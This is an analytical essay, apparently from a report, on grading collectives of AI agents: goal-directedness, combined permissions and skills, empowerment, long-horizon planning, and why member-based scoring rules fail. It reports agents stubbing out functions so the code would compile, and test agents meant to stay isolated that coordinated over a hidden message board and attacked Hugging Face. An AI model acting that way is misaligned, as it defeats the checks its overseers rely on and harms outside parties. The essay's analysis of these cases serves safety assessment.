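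- Each member's policy is fixed, whatever the other members' policies are and however the environment works.
- The simple model keeps every distinction in the information on which the group's decision depends.

The proof matches any two circumstances in the simple model with their counterparts in the detailed one. The members have the same policies in both, so they react to the same information in the same way. Since the simple model keeps all of that information, the group's policy is also the same in both.

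The condition about information prevents a group from being counted as adapting when it only appears to adapt. Suppose a group of building-control agents always opens the doors in a fire and closes them in a flood. If fires became more common, a simple model that recorded both events as "alarm" would show the doors opening more often after an alarm. The group would seem to have changed its policy, although no member had.

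How reassuring this is depends on what counts as a policy. In this strict sense, a language model whose weights stay fixed during use has a single policy that covers everything it might read. A team of such models could revise its plans after every error message and still not be a non-trivial agent, because all its revisions would follow from fixed policies. An assessor can avoid this by including training in the causal game, so that changing the rewards changes the policy. But then the members' policies are no longer fixed, and the result doesn't apply.

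The same problem affects one use that Jørgensen and colleagues have in mind. In debate, a proposed safety method, AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate could fail if the debaters colluded, and results of this kind might help rule out collusion. But debaters that learn by competing with each other have policies that respond to each other, so this particular result wouldn't cover them. The paper describes the result as a first example and calls for a more complete theory.

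### Objections to inferring goals from behaviour

A sceptic could object that some objective fits any system. If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, then every action is a best response to it, and a stone is a perfectly rational agent. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this but reply that such a description yields neither false predictions nor informative ones, so they introduce the idea of a non-trivial agent.

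That definition excludes the stone, which never changes its policy, but not every case the sceptic has in mind. A system whose policy changed erratically would still be a best responder to a constant utility, and it would count as non-trivial because it changes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure handles this case better. Every policy does equally well on a constant objective, so the only model of an agent with that objective is random behaviour, and that model predicts no better than guessing. An assessor who claims that a collective has a goal should be able to name something the goal rules out.

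Another objection is that a system isn't an agent just because treating it as one helps predict its behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues offer rational, goal-driven behaviour as a starting point that works for individuals and groups alike, not a full account of agency. They compare it to the everyday claim that a country wants something, which is an approximation but often a useful one. Hammond and colleagues likewise ascribe goals only where doing so helps with prediction.

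The reply is good enough for grading goal-directedness, because Chan and colleagues define that in terms of behaving *as though* there were an objective. It would not be enough for deciding whether to blame or punish a collective. List's conditions for group agency, for instance, require states that represent the world and motivate action, and a pattern in behaviour doesn't prove that a group has them.

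### The coding team, the panel and the market

The coding team would probably pass an approximate version of the causal test. If the human asks for a booking page in Spanish, or a payment service stops working, the team's joint behaviour should change in ways that still lead to a working page. The goal "deliver what the human asked for" would predict these changes. But the lead agent has the same goal, so the team's goal isn't new.

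The workers and the reviewer could also resemble an actor and a critic. Each worker tries to write code that the reviewer will approve, and the reviewer tries to predict whether code will work for customers. If the reviewer predicts accurately, the team produces working software even though no member aims at it, but if the reviewer looks only at test results, the team produces code that passes tests. An assessor could distinguish these cases by changing something that matters to customers but that no test covers, such as how the page displays on an old phone. If the reviewer receives customers' complaints and the team's code doesn't change, passing tests better describes the team's goal.

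The panel's nine copies all try to answer the question correctly, and that objective also predicts the majority's answer. Voting may make the panel better or worse at this, but it adds no goal. The exception would be a panel that votes on the steps of an argument instead of on the conclusion, because it could give an answer that every copy rejects, although this would be rare among copies that usually agree.

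Of the three, the market most plausibly has a goal that no member holds. Suppose three buyers would pay up to 10, 8 and 3 for a machine part, and three sellers would accept no less than 2, 5 and 9. At any price between 5 and 8, two trades take place, and the total gain is (10 + 8) − (2 + 5) = 11, the most that any set of trades could give. If the second seller's costs then rise from 5 to 9, the price settles between 8 and 9 and one trade takes place, which again gives the largest possible total gain. The goal "maximise the total gain from trade" predicts both outcomes, but each agent cares only about its own owner's gain.

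An assessor who accepts prediction as sufficient would therefore have to move such a market from GC.0 to at least GC.1, even though there is no instruction or plan. The grade would hold only while the agents competed. If the sellers agreed to hold back parts to raise the price, some worthwhile trades wouldn't happen, and the sellers' joint profit would predict the market's behaviour better than the total gain would.

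## Impact and breadth from combined permissions and skills

A collective can change the world a great deal whether or not it has a goal. Three dimensions cover its impact and breadth. Directness of impact, from Chan and colleagues, concerns whether a human comes between an action and its effect. The other two come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Efficacy is causal power, weighted by how much the environment matters to people, and generality is the range of tasks the collective can perform.

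Directness and efficacy often rise together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars, and the second is higher on both. But efficacy includes the size of the effect, so an adviser that only recommends trades to a huge pension fund, which nearly always follows the advice, would have high efficacy and no directness.

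### Combined permissions

Permissions combine when one member can prepare something that another can put into effect. In the coding team, the workers can write code but not release it, and the deployment agent can release code but not write it. The efficacy matrix gives these illustrative levels:

| Member or unit | Environment | Impact | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent, workers, reviewer | Simulated: a test copy of the software that the team can reset | Constrained: each plans, changes or approves code in the test copy | E.1 |
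| Deployment agent | Live service, treated as mediated | Constrained: releases approved code by a fixed procedure | E.2 |
| Team | Live service, treated as mediated | Intermediate: can rebuild the booking service and keep it that way | E.3 |

Treating the live service as a mediated environment is a compromise, since live software fits none of the matrix's three categories well. If the service counted as physical instead, the deployment agent would be at E.3 and the team at E.4. The team is one level higher either way because it has a larger impact in the same environment.

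Every release goes through the deployment agent, but its role only lets it decide whether to release code that others wrote. It shouldn't get credit for everything the team causes, just as a courier shouldn't get credit for the contents of every parcel.

Permissions can also combine by accident. Suppose one agent may read customers' records but can't contact anyone outside the company, while another may send emails but can't read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but if the first can send messages to the second, together they can email the records to a stranger. An audit that checked each agent's permissions separately would miss this. The auditor also needs to know what each agent can pass to which others, because the two agents' permissions combine only if there is a link between them.

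### Actions that pass through several agents

A worker's code reaches customers only after the lead agent merges it, the reviewer approves it and the deployment agent releases it. The worker's effect on customers is still fully direct under Chan and colleagues' definition, because only a human counts as a mediator, though most people would call it indirect. Adding more agents to the chain does not change this, so the team matches its workers on directness although it exceeds them on efficacy.

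This makes sense if directness is meant to show whether a human could stop an action. As with autonomy, though, a high grade is possible with strict AI checks or with none.

A human in the chain reduces directness only for the effects that pass through that human. If a person approves every release but the workers can also edit a settings file that the live service reads, those edits still reach customers directly. The assessor therefore has to trace each route from the members to the outside world.

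### Empowerment and joint actions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring an agent's impact by its empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the concept, defines this as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. Channel capacity is the most information that can get from one end of a channel to the other. For an agent, it measures how far the choice of action can determine what happens next:

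*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′),

where *A* is the action, *S*′ is the later state, and *I* is the mutual information, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions. If each action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, a known result that *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates.

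For a collective, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, replace the single action with a joint action, which lists one action for each member:

*E*(joint) = max *I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ; *S*′).

They call this the empowerment of the collective, viewed as a single organism. Suppose a worker can write any of eight new versions of a booking page, and the deployment agent can release it or keep the old page.

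| Who chooses | What the other agent does | Empowerment over the live page |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Never releases | 0 bits |
| Worker | Releases at random, half the time | 1.5 bits |
| Worker | Always releases | 3 bits |
| Deployment agent | Has written one particular version | 1 bit |
| Both together | – | About 3.2 bits |

Together they can bring about nine different pages, so their joint empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Van der Heiden and colleagues note that joint empowerment is an upper bound on each member's own, so a collective can never score below its highest-scoring member on this measure. The worker's own empowerment depends entirely on what the deployment agent does, so an assessor has to make an assumption about how the other members behave before grading any one of them. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues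 (2026) treat the other agents' actions as noise, as in the second row.

Turning bits into levels also requires choosing a maximum to divide by, because empowerment in bits can exceed 1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose that scores above 0 and below 0.33 indicate constrained impact, scores from 0.33 to below 0.67 intermediate impact, and higher scores comprehensive impact. If the booking page could take 512 distinguishable forms, the maximum would be 9 bits. The deployment agent would then score 0.11 and the pair 0.35, which matches the grades above. With 4,096 forms, the maximum would be 12 bits and the pair would score 0.26, which indicates only constrained impact. Bits also don't measure importance, so a choice among eight colour schemes counts for more than a choice between cutting a hospital's power and leaving it on.

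For a real team, an evaluator would need a list of the joint actions that the members' permissions allow, a description of the outside world, and a model of how each joint action changes it. The list alone is a problem because seven members with ten possible actions each have ten million joint actions, and 10²¹ three-step sequences of them. Shah and colleagues point out that channel capacity is generally intractable for nonlinear systems. They approximate it by assuming that small changes in action have proportional effects, an assumption that suits moving bodies better than software.

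Another approach is to estimate empowerment from records of what agents did. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) trains a neural network to estimate how much knowing an agent's action improves the prediction of a later observation. This measures the influence of the actions an agent takes, rather than the maximum influence it could have. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page to reach a shop's administration panel. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects approximation error, but the gap suggests that the method can detect when an agent gains a permission.

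An evaluator could apply the same method to a team by pooling its members' actions, but varied mistakes might inflate the result. In a customer-service test where every model failed most tasks, Song and colleagues found that smaller models scored higher because their invalid tool calls produced many different error messages. They also acknowledge that the measure leaves out influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. This gap is serious when grading a lead agent, which works almost entirely through others, but matters less for the team as a whole, because the lead agent's influence on the workers is internal to the team.

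### Combined skills

Skills combine when members are good at different tasks and each task reaches the right member. Suppose a firm has five specialist agents, one each for accounts, contracts, translation, software faults and poster design. Each masters a set of closely related tasks, so each is at G.2. A sixth agent, the router, reads incoming requests and passes each one to a specialist. Sorting requests is a single task, so the router is at G.1. If it sorts well, the collective works across domains that draw on numerical, linguistic and creative abilities, which puts it at G.3 even though no member is above G.2.

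Suppose each specialist succeeds at 90% of tasks in its own field and 5% of tasks in the others. A router that sends everything to the accounts agent leaves the collective at G.2, because the collective then succeeds at almost nothing but accounts. A router that picks at random does worse, with a success rate of 22% in every field. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set no pass mark, but if an assessor required 70% in each field, the router would have to choose the right specialist at least 76.5% of the time.

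*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. Bad routing reduces a collective's effective variety without changing its intrinsic variety. A collective's generality grade should depend on effective variety, so the assessor has to submit tasks to the whole collective instead of adding up the specialists' skills.

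It is debatable whether a collective that routes requests to specialists is general. If someone asks the firm's agents to plan a delivery route, all five may be unable to do it, whereas a single agent at G.3 might work it out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on a definition of generality by Morris and colleagues that includes the ability to learn new skills. G.3 as worded requires only success across different domains, so the specialists qualify, but their grade does not reliably predict how they would handle unfamiliar work. Requests that span two fields are also difficult. To check whether a Spanish contract is enforceable, the firm needs both the translation agent and the contracts agent, and a router that can pick only one will fail.

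Combining skills doesn't raise the coding team above G.3, the level of its lead agent. The lead agent is at that level because it interprets the human's request, designs the product and plans the work. The workers and the reviewer are at G.2 because they do related programming tasks, and the deployment agent is at G.1. These agents add programming and code release to the lead agent's skills, but the team is still far from covering the majority of human cognitive tasks, as G.4 requires.

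### Requisite variety

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems, has a more general account of why ranges of ability don't simply add up. In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply to AI agents. The variety *V* of a system is the logarithm of the number of states one can distinguish in it. If a regulator with variety *V*(*R*) tries to control an environment with variety *V*(*E*), the variety left over is at least

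*V*(*E*) − *V*(*R*).

Suppose a support desk faces 16 kinds of problem, each needing its own response. An agent with four responses has 2 bits of variety against the environment's 4, so at least 2 bits remain in the outcomes. Customers will therefore experience at least four different outcomes, when the desk wanted only a solved problem.

Wang and colleagues argue that a collective's variety isn't the sum of its members' varieties, because it depends on how they coordinate and how much their abilities overlap. Two agents with eight responses each, or 3 bits, show how much this matters:

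| Arrangement | Distinct responses | Collective variety |
|---|---|---|
| One agent answers each problem; same eight responses | 8 | 3 bits |
| One agent answers each problem; four responses in common | 12 | About 3.6 bits |
| One agent answers each problem; no responses in common | 16 | 4 bits |
| Both act at once, and every pair of actions has a different effect | 64 | 6 bits |

Only the last arrangement reaches the sum of 6 bits. Wang and colleagues count overlap as redundancy, which makes a system more reliable but doesn't let it cover more. The panel's nine copies are an extreme case, because together they have the same range of possible answers as one copy. Elsewhere, their paper claims that a multi-agent system has more variety than any of its components, and it mentions majority voting as a possible implementation. By the paper's own reasoning about overlap, that claim is false for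 identical copies.

The law also applies to what a system can distinguish. A router that recognises only "words" and "numbers" can treat requests in at most two ways, even with five specialists behind it. Wang and colleagues add that a system with a large range of options needs capacity to choose among them. Adding specialists therefore makes routing harder.

Coordination also reduces the number of separate problems a collective can handle at once. According to *The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems* (2018), responding to a change in the environment at scale *k* requires *k* parts to act together. Twelve agents that work separately can deal with twelve small faults at once but can't handle a failure that needs three of them to act together. In fixed groups of three, they could handle four such failures at once but could no longer respond to twelve separate faults.

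These arguments identify limits on what a collective can do and explain why its breadth is hard to predict from a list of members, but they don't provide a grade. Wang and colleagues' position paper has no experiments and leaves open how to assign roles so that members cover as much as possible with little overlap.

### Large effects without a shared goal

The market can have a large impact without anyone intending it. Suppose each of 100 agents either buys or sells one unit of steel, and the price depends only on how many buy. There are 101 possible prices, so the agents' joint empowerment over the price is log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. If the other 99 choose at random, a single agent's empowerment is about 0.007 bits, and the sum over all 100 agents is only about 0.7 bits.

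But the 6.7-bit figure applies only if someone coordinates all 100 choices, and in a market nobody does. Measuring the agents' actual behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because if they all bought or sold at random, their actions would still carry about 4.4 bits of information about the price, even though no one would be steering it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of efficacy doesn't settle how to grade a market of trading agents. They define efficacy as the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment, but they also describe it as the level of control an agent can exercise over outcomes. The two hardly differ for an agent with a task, but a market affects the price of steel without controlling it, so its efficacy is high by the first description and arguably zero by the second. The first seems better for governance, because a builder who can no longer afford steel is harmed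 just as much whether or not anyone chose the price. If trading environments count as mediated, like the live booking service, each agent's impact is constrained (E.2). If the agents' trades together keep prices high for months, the market's impact is intermediate (E.3).

Some of this is accumulation, which Hammond and colleagues exclude from their definition of emergent behaviour. It still counts towards efficacy, which concerns the size of the effect, whether or not the effect is new in kind.

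Agents can also produce a new pattern without a shared objective. Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 125 agents, each of which tried only to increase its own empowerment, and the flock split into two bands that moved in opposite directions. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents with a similar motive, to keep as many different future views open as possible, flew together in one direction. A small change in what individuals seek can thus greatly change how the group moves. These agents are far simpler than traders, so the simulations are weak evidence about markets.

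The market is also harder to restrain than the coding team. An operator can cut the coding team off from the live service by withdrawing the deployment agent's permission. The market's influence over prices doesn't depend on any single permission, so whoever runs the exchange would have to limit trading by many agents. The market's directness is mixed, since 70 agents trade without asking anyone and 30 need their owners' approval. The share of trade that no human approves is a better measure of directness than the number of agents, because those 30 could make most of the purchases.

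## Plans that outlast any single agent

A market carries on when individual traders leave, and a team of agents can likewise keep working after any one of them has stopped. Whether this makes the team better at long-term planning depends on what the term covers. Chan and colleagues include both decisions that depend on one another over time and predictions over a long horizon. Applied to a collective, this mixes three quantities:

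- Look-ahead is how far into the future a plan or prediction reaches. A climate model looks a century ahead but can finish its work in weeks.
- Duration is how long the work continues. A spam filter may run for years, though it judges each email separately.
- Continuity is how reliably later steps build on earlier ones. A mathematical proof might take an hour to write, but most lines rely on the lines before them.

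Chan and colleagues provide no levels, but an assessor can estimate these quantities in hours or steps and compare a collective with its members. A collective can most easily exceed its members in duration, because an operator can replace agents that stop. Look-ahead is harder to increase, because the longest plan a team follows usually comes from one member or from a human. A collective can have more or less continuity than its members, because it adds both checks and handovers.

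The panel looks no further ahead and lasts no longer than any one of its copies, because each copy answers once and stops. The market can run for years, and the price of steel for delivery next year may reflect its members' forecasts, but no plan connects one trade to the next.

### What stops a single agent

An agent's context window holds a limited amount of text. ODSC's *Scaling Inference Compute with Coding Agent Teams* describes how every file a coding agent opens and every test it runs takes up space, and how the model's attention degrades as the window fills. Operators may also cap the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that an agent can process, because each token costs money. If the operator closes the session or the machine restarts, the agent loses whatever it hasn't saved.

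A collective gets past these limits by keeping its plan outside its members. Suppose the coding team needs three weeks to build the booking system, and no session lasts longer than a day. The lead agent writes the plan to a shared file and keeps a list of which tasks are open, taken or finished. Each worker adds a short summary when it finishes. Each following day, a new lead agent reads these files and continues, so the team follows one plan for all three weeks.

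A single agent can also carry a plan forward by leaving notes for its next session. Deciding whether its 21 sessions count as one agent or 21 raises the problem of counting members again. An assessor who compared a team with shared files to a lone agent without notes would mostly be measuring the value of the files.

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), an article on software that lets agents' work survive failures, warns that durable work isn't necessarily correct, partly because the world changes while an agent waits. The coding team, for example, could resume perfectly after a week's interruption and build a feature that the human no longer wants.

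### What a handover loses

Written records tend to preserve decisions better than the reasons for them. Suppose the first lead agent tries a payment provider, finds that refunds fail, and then chooses another. The task list records only the choice. On day nine, a new lead agent sees that the rejected provider is cheaper, switches to it and runs into the same fault. Failed attempts, doubts and half-finished work are easy to leave out of a summary, and the next agent can't ask about them once its predecessor has stopped.

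Losses accumulate if each agent summarises the previous agent's summary. If a requirement has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, its chance of surviving ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If every agent reads the original request instead, each has a 95% chance of noticing the requirement. Real losses may be less evenly spread, since Xu and colleagues found that most of the limits that were lost disappeared the first time one agent passed the task to another. Any mistake in a shared original also reaches every agent.

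### The reliability of long plans

Suppose a plan has *n* steps, each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and a single uncorrected error ruins the plan. If a checking agent catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

If a plan has 500 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the plan's chance of success without checking is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If a checking agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the plan succeeds 61% of the time. Checking raises the number of consecutive steps that a team has an even chance of completing from 69 to about 693.

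The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that the checker is equally likely to catch any of them, and that it never breaks correct work. Changing the assumptions about the checker changes the result a great deal:

| Checking | Chance that all 500 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| One checker repairs 90% of errors | 61% |
| A second checker independently repairs 90% of the remaining errors | 95% |
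| A second checker misses the same errors as the first | 61% |
| One checker repairs only 50% of errors | 8% |
| One checker repairs 90% of errors but breaks one correct step in 200 | 5% |

An evaluator could easily mistake the 8% case for the 61% case. A checker that runs on the same model as the workers might catch 90% of the errors the evaluator plants but only half of those the workers make.

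When errors cluster in particular plans, by contrast, more plans succeed. Suppose agents make no errors in half of all plans, and in the other half each step fails 2% of the time. The average failure rate is still 1%, but about 50% of plans succeed without any checking, because nearly all the errors fall in plans that were almost certain to fail.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides some evidence of clustering. The non-profit tested an agent running on GPT-5, a model from 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result all six times. Copies of one model therefore seem to fail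 at the same tasks. These results don't measure how well copies check one another, because a copy might still notice an error in finished work that it would have made itself.

The formula also treats every missed error as fatal. In software, a later test often reveals an earlier mistake, and the team can go back and fix it.

### The Bun port

Developers use Bun to build and run JavaScript software. In May 2026, AI agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he supervised the translation. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the Claude model that the agents ran on, so he isn't a neutral observer. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun inside his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool. This supports Sumner's claim that the Rust version is in use,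 but not his account of how the agents produced it.

The original program had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. One engineer supervised the port, which took 11 days and used about 50 workflows (programmed loops that assign tasks to agents). Typically, one agent wrote code, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

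The agents relied on shared files, including a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust and a list of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. When the agents had translated everything, none of it worked, and reorganising the code revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. A workflow saved these errors to a file and divided them among the agents. Later, the agents used failing tests as their task list. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23.

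The plan had to recover from errors from the first day. It could do so because Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks, which worked whether the program was in Zig or Rust. The checks also didn't depend on Claude's judgement.

The reviewers were also all Claude. Each saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. This should prevent a reviewer from accepting the author's mistaken reasoning, but it can't remove blind spots that come from shared training. The port introduced 19 known regressions (faults in things that used to work), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Two copies of one model could easily miss such differences, as could a human.

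One regression came from an unfinished handover. The translated code contained a temporary value for a size limit, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right one, but no later phase did. As a result, Bun could store only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, too few for some real projects.

Sumner did most of the planning ahead. He decided to translate everything at once, to keep the original structure and postpone improvements, and to try three files before the other 1,445. He and Claude spent about three hours discussing the rules that went into the translation guide. For most of the 11 days, he watched the workflows and had Claude change them when something went wrong. At one point, agents that were supposed to make the code compile replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins until he changed the reviewers' instructions.

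The agents planned within the phases Sumner set. For example, they worked out where to move code with circular dependencies. The old program also left less to plan, since each Zig file specified what its Rust counterpart had to do. If Sumner is outside the collective, as a principal should be, the port is evidence that a collective can work for longer than its members can, but much weaker evidence that it can plan further ahead.

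According to Cognizant's *Beyond the agent harness* (2026), giving agents a human-written plan raised their scores by 14 to 35 points on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test with 512 software tools.

### The July 2026 message board

In July 2026, a collective kept a joint effort going for days without a human supervisor. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

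Some agents had enough budget to run for days, while others had little left. About ten hours after one agent set up the main message board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent passed its notes to this successor, which then assigned work to hundreds of agents, and they often delegated parts of it further. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to the successor.

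Some work continued after the agents that began it had stopped. When one line of investigation lapsed, the coordinator read the reports that short-lived agents had left and assigned other agents to continue it. The agents also named owners for shared resources. When one owner stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over.

The collective coped less well with losing many members at once. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, since the agents hadn't expected to run out of budget together. Activity fell sharply, although a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a way of signing messages that earlier agents had introduced.

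The length of the effort is weak evidence that the collective outlasted its members, because some members ran for several days. The handovers are better evidence. Wijk and colleagues also judge that the collective reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but no experiment tested this.

Their investigation had other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed on the questions with them and could redact non-public information. Their transcripts covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and caught these agents making errors. They warn that the summaries may exaggerate how well the collective coordinated.

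The case also fits poorly with Chan and colleagues' definition, which refers to a system's design or training, because nobody designed this collective. But according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has explained that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another. That training may have prepared the agents to plan together. An assessor who required someone to have designed the collective for planning would overlook the planning it did.

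### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizon is the most prominent measure of how long a task an agent can complete. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't imply that the agent works for 16 hours or plans 16 hours ahead. Of the three parts of long-term planning, the time horizon comes closest to measuring continuity.

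METR leaves out work that splits easily into smaller tasks. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, much of the translation of Bun's 1,448 files consisted of short tasks, while finding faults in the assembled program was a longer task.

The horizons come from over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The results also depend on how evaluators treat cheating, as METR (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remained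 weaker where success depends on judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful. This weakness matters for look-ahead because a long plan often starts with a judgement about what is worth doing.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI reported that its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

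METR has published time horizons only for single agents, each working within limits on tokens and time. To measure a team's horizon, an evaluator would need tasks that don't split into independent parts and that exceed what any member can do in one session. The evaluator could also replace members partway through. If the team's success rate then fell sharply, its plan would have depended on something missing from the shared files.

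## Rules for deriving a collective's scores from its members' scores

Most published measurements, like METR's time horizons, are of single agents. It would therefore be convenient if an assessor could grade each member of a collective and calculate the collective's levels from the results. A member-based rule does this from the members' levels alone. Each of the usual candidates is plausible somewhere:

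| Rule | Where it is plausible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Goal complexity, when one member holds the whole plan; efficacy, when members act separately | A lead agent at GC.4 with simpler workers makes a team at GC.4 |
| Lowest | Autonomy, when work passes through every member and people outside supervise each one | Three agents handle an invoice in turn; if one needs a person's approval, so does the chain |
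| Average | Measured quantities, when each task goes to a random member | Two agents that succeed at 60% and 80% of tasks succeed at 70% together |
| Sum | Quantities that accumulate | Ten agents that may each spend $500 a day can spend $5,000 |
| Weighted by role | Autonomy, when one member makes most of the decisions | The lead agent counts for half and the others share the rest |

The average and the sum work better for real quantities than for ranks. Weighting by role departs slightly from a purely member-based rule because the assessor also has to know which member is the lead agent, which the other rules don't require.

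### The coding team's levels

The table lists the coding team's levels from the earlier discussions of autonomy, goal complexity, and impact and breadth. All the levels are illustrative, since nobody has graded a real team this way.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Each of the four workers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
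| Deployment agent | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.29 | 1.14 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| Highest | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 9 | 8 | 15 | 14 |
| Team, scored directly | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The team scores higher than any of its members on autonomy and efficacy, and the same as its best member on goal complexity and generality. The "highest" rule comes closest, but its scores for autonomy and efficacy are one level too low. Adding the members' scores gives totals above the scale's maximum.

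Weighting by role doesn't help. If the lead agent gets half the weight, the results are 2.00, 1.08, 2.92 and 2.42. Even if it gets all the weight, the team's autonomy comes out at 3, because a weighted average cannot exceed its highest input. An assessor could instead add one level to the highest member score. That is right for autonomy and efficacy but puts goal complexity at 5 and generality at 4, both too high.

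### Why averages of ranks mislead

When collectives are ranked by the average of their members' levels, the ranking can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one trio of agents has members at levels 1, 1 and 4, and another has members at levels 2, 2 and 3. Their averages are 2.00 and 2.33, so the second trio ranks higher. Because the levels give only an order, an assessor could just as well relabel level 4 as 10 and level 5 as 11. The averages would then be 4.00 and 2.33, and the first trio would rank higher although no agent had changed. The medians are 1 and 2 under both sets of labels, so ranking by median puts the second trio higher either way.

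*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) gives a general account, from measurement theory, of which rules remain valid when the levels are relabelled. It rules out the arithmetic mean but allows the median, the highest level and the lowest level. It also allows combinations of "higher of" and "lower of" for particular members, such as the lower of the lead agent's level and the reviewer's. Taking the most common level also remains valid under relabelling, but the result can fall when a member's level rises. If three members are at levels 1, 3 and 3, the most common level is 3. If one of them rises from 3 to 4, all three levels are equally common, and the usual tie-break of taking the lowest gives 1.

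A rule that gives the same level after the scale is relabelled cannot show that a collective exceeds its members, unless it places the collective at the very top of the scale. Suppose a rule puts a collective at 4 when its members are at 1 and 3. If we relabel 4 as 4.5 and leave 1 and 3 alone, the rule still gives 4 because its inputs are the same, but the level it was supposed to give is now called 4.5. A rule can avoid this only by returning the label of one of the members. Marichal and Mesiar note an exception for scales whose end points keep their labels, where a rule may also return the top or bottom level.

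Because A.0 to A.5 have fixed verbal definitions, an assessor could write a table that gives the collective's level for each pair of member levels. For example, it could assign A.4 to a collective whose members are at A.3 and A.1. For two members and six levels, there are about 10²⁸ such tables. Only four rules for two members work however finely someone divides the scale: take the first member's level, the second's, the lower or the higher. Any other table would need rewriting if someone split A.3 into two levels. It would also depend only on the members' levels, which causes problems however the assessor labels them.

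### The argument against member-based rules

The argument has two premises:

1. A member-based rule gives the same result for any two collectives whose members have the same levels.
2. Two collectives can have members at the same levels and still differ in autonomy or efficacy, because their arrangements differ.

When that happens, the rule assigns both collectives the same level, which must be wrong for at least one of them. So no member-based rule is correct for all collectives.

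The first premise is true by definition. For the second, suppose seven people each use one of the coding team's agents. The lead agent plans practice projects, and its user makes the critical decisions. The workers and the reviewer each do one job on practice software that their users reset every evening. The deployment agent releases code that human programmers wrote. An operator then connects the seven agents into the coding team.

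| | Run separately | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | A.3, E.1 | A.3, E.1 |
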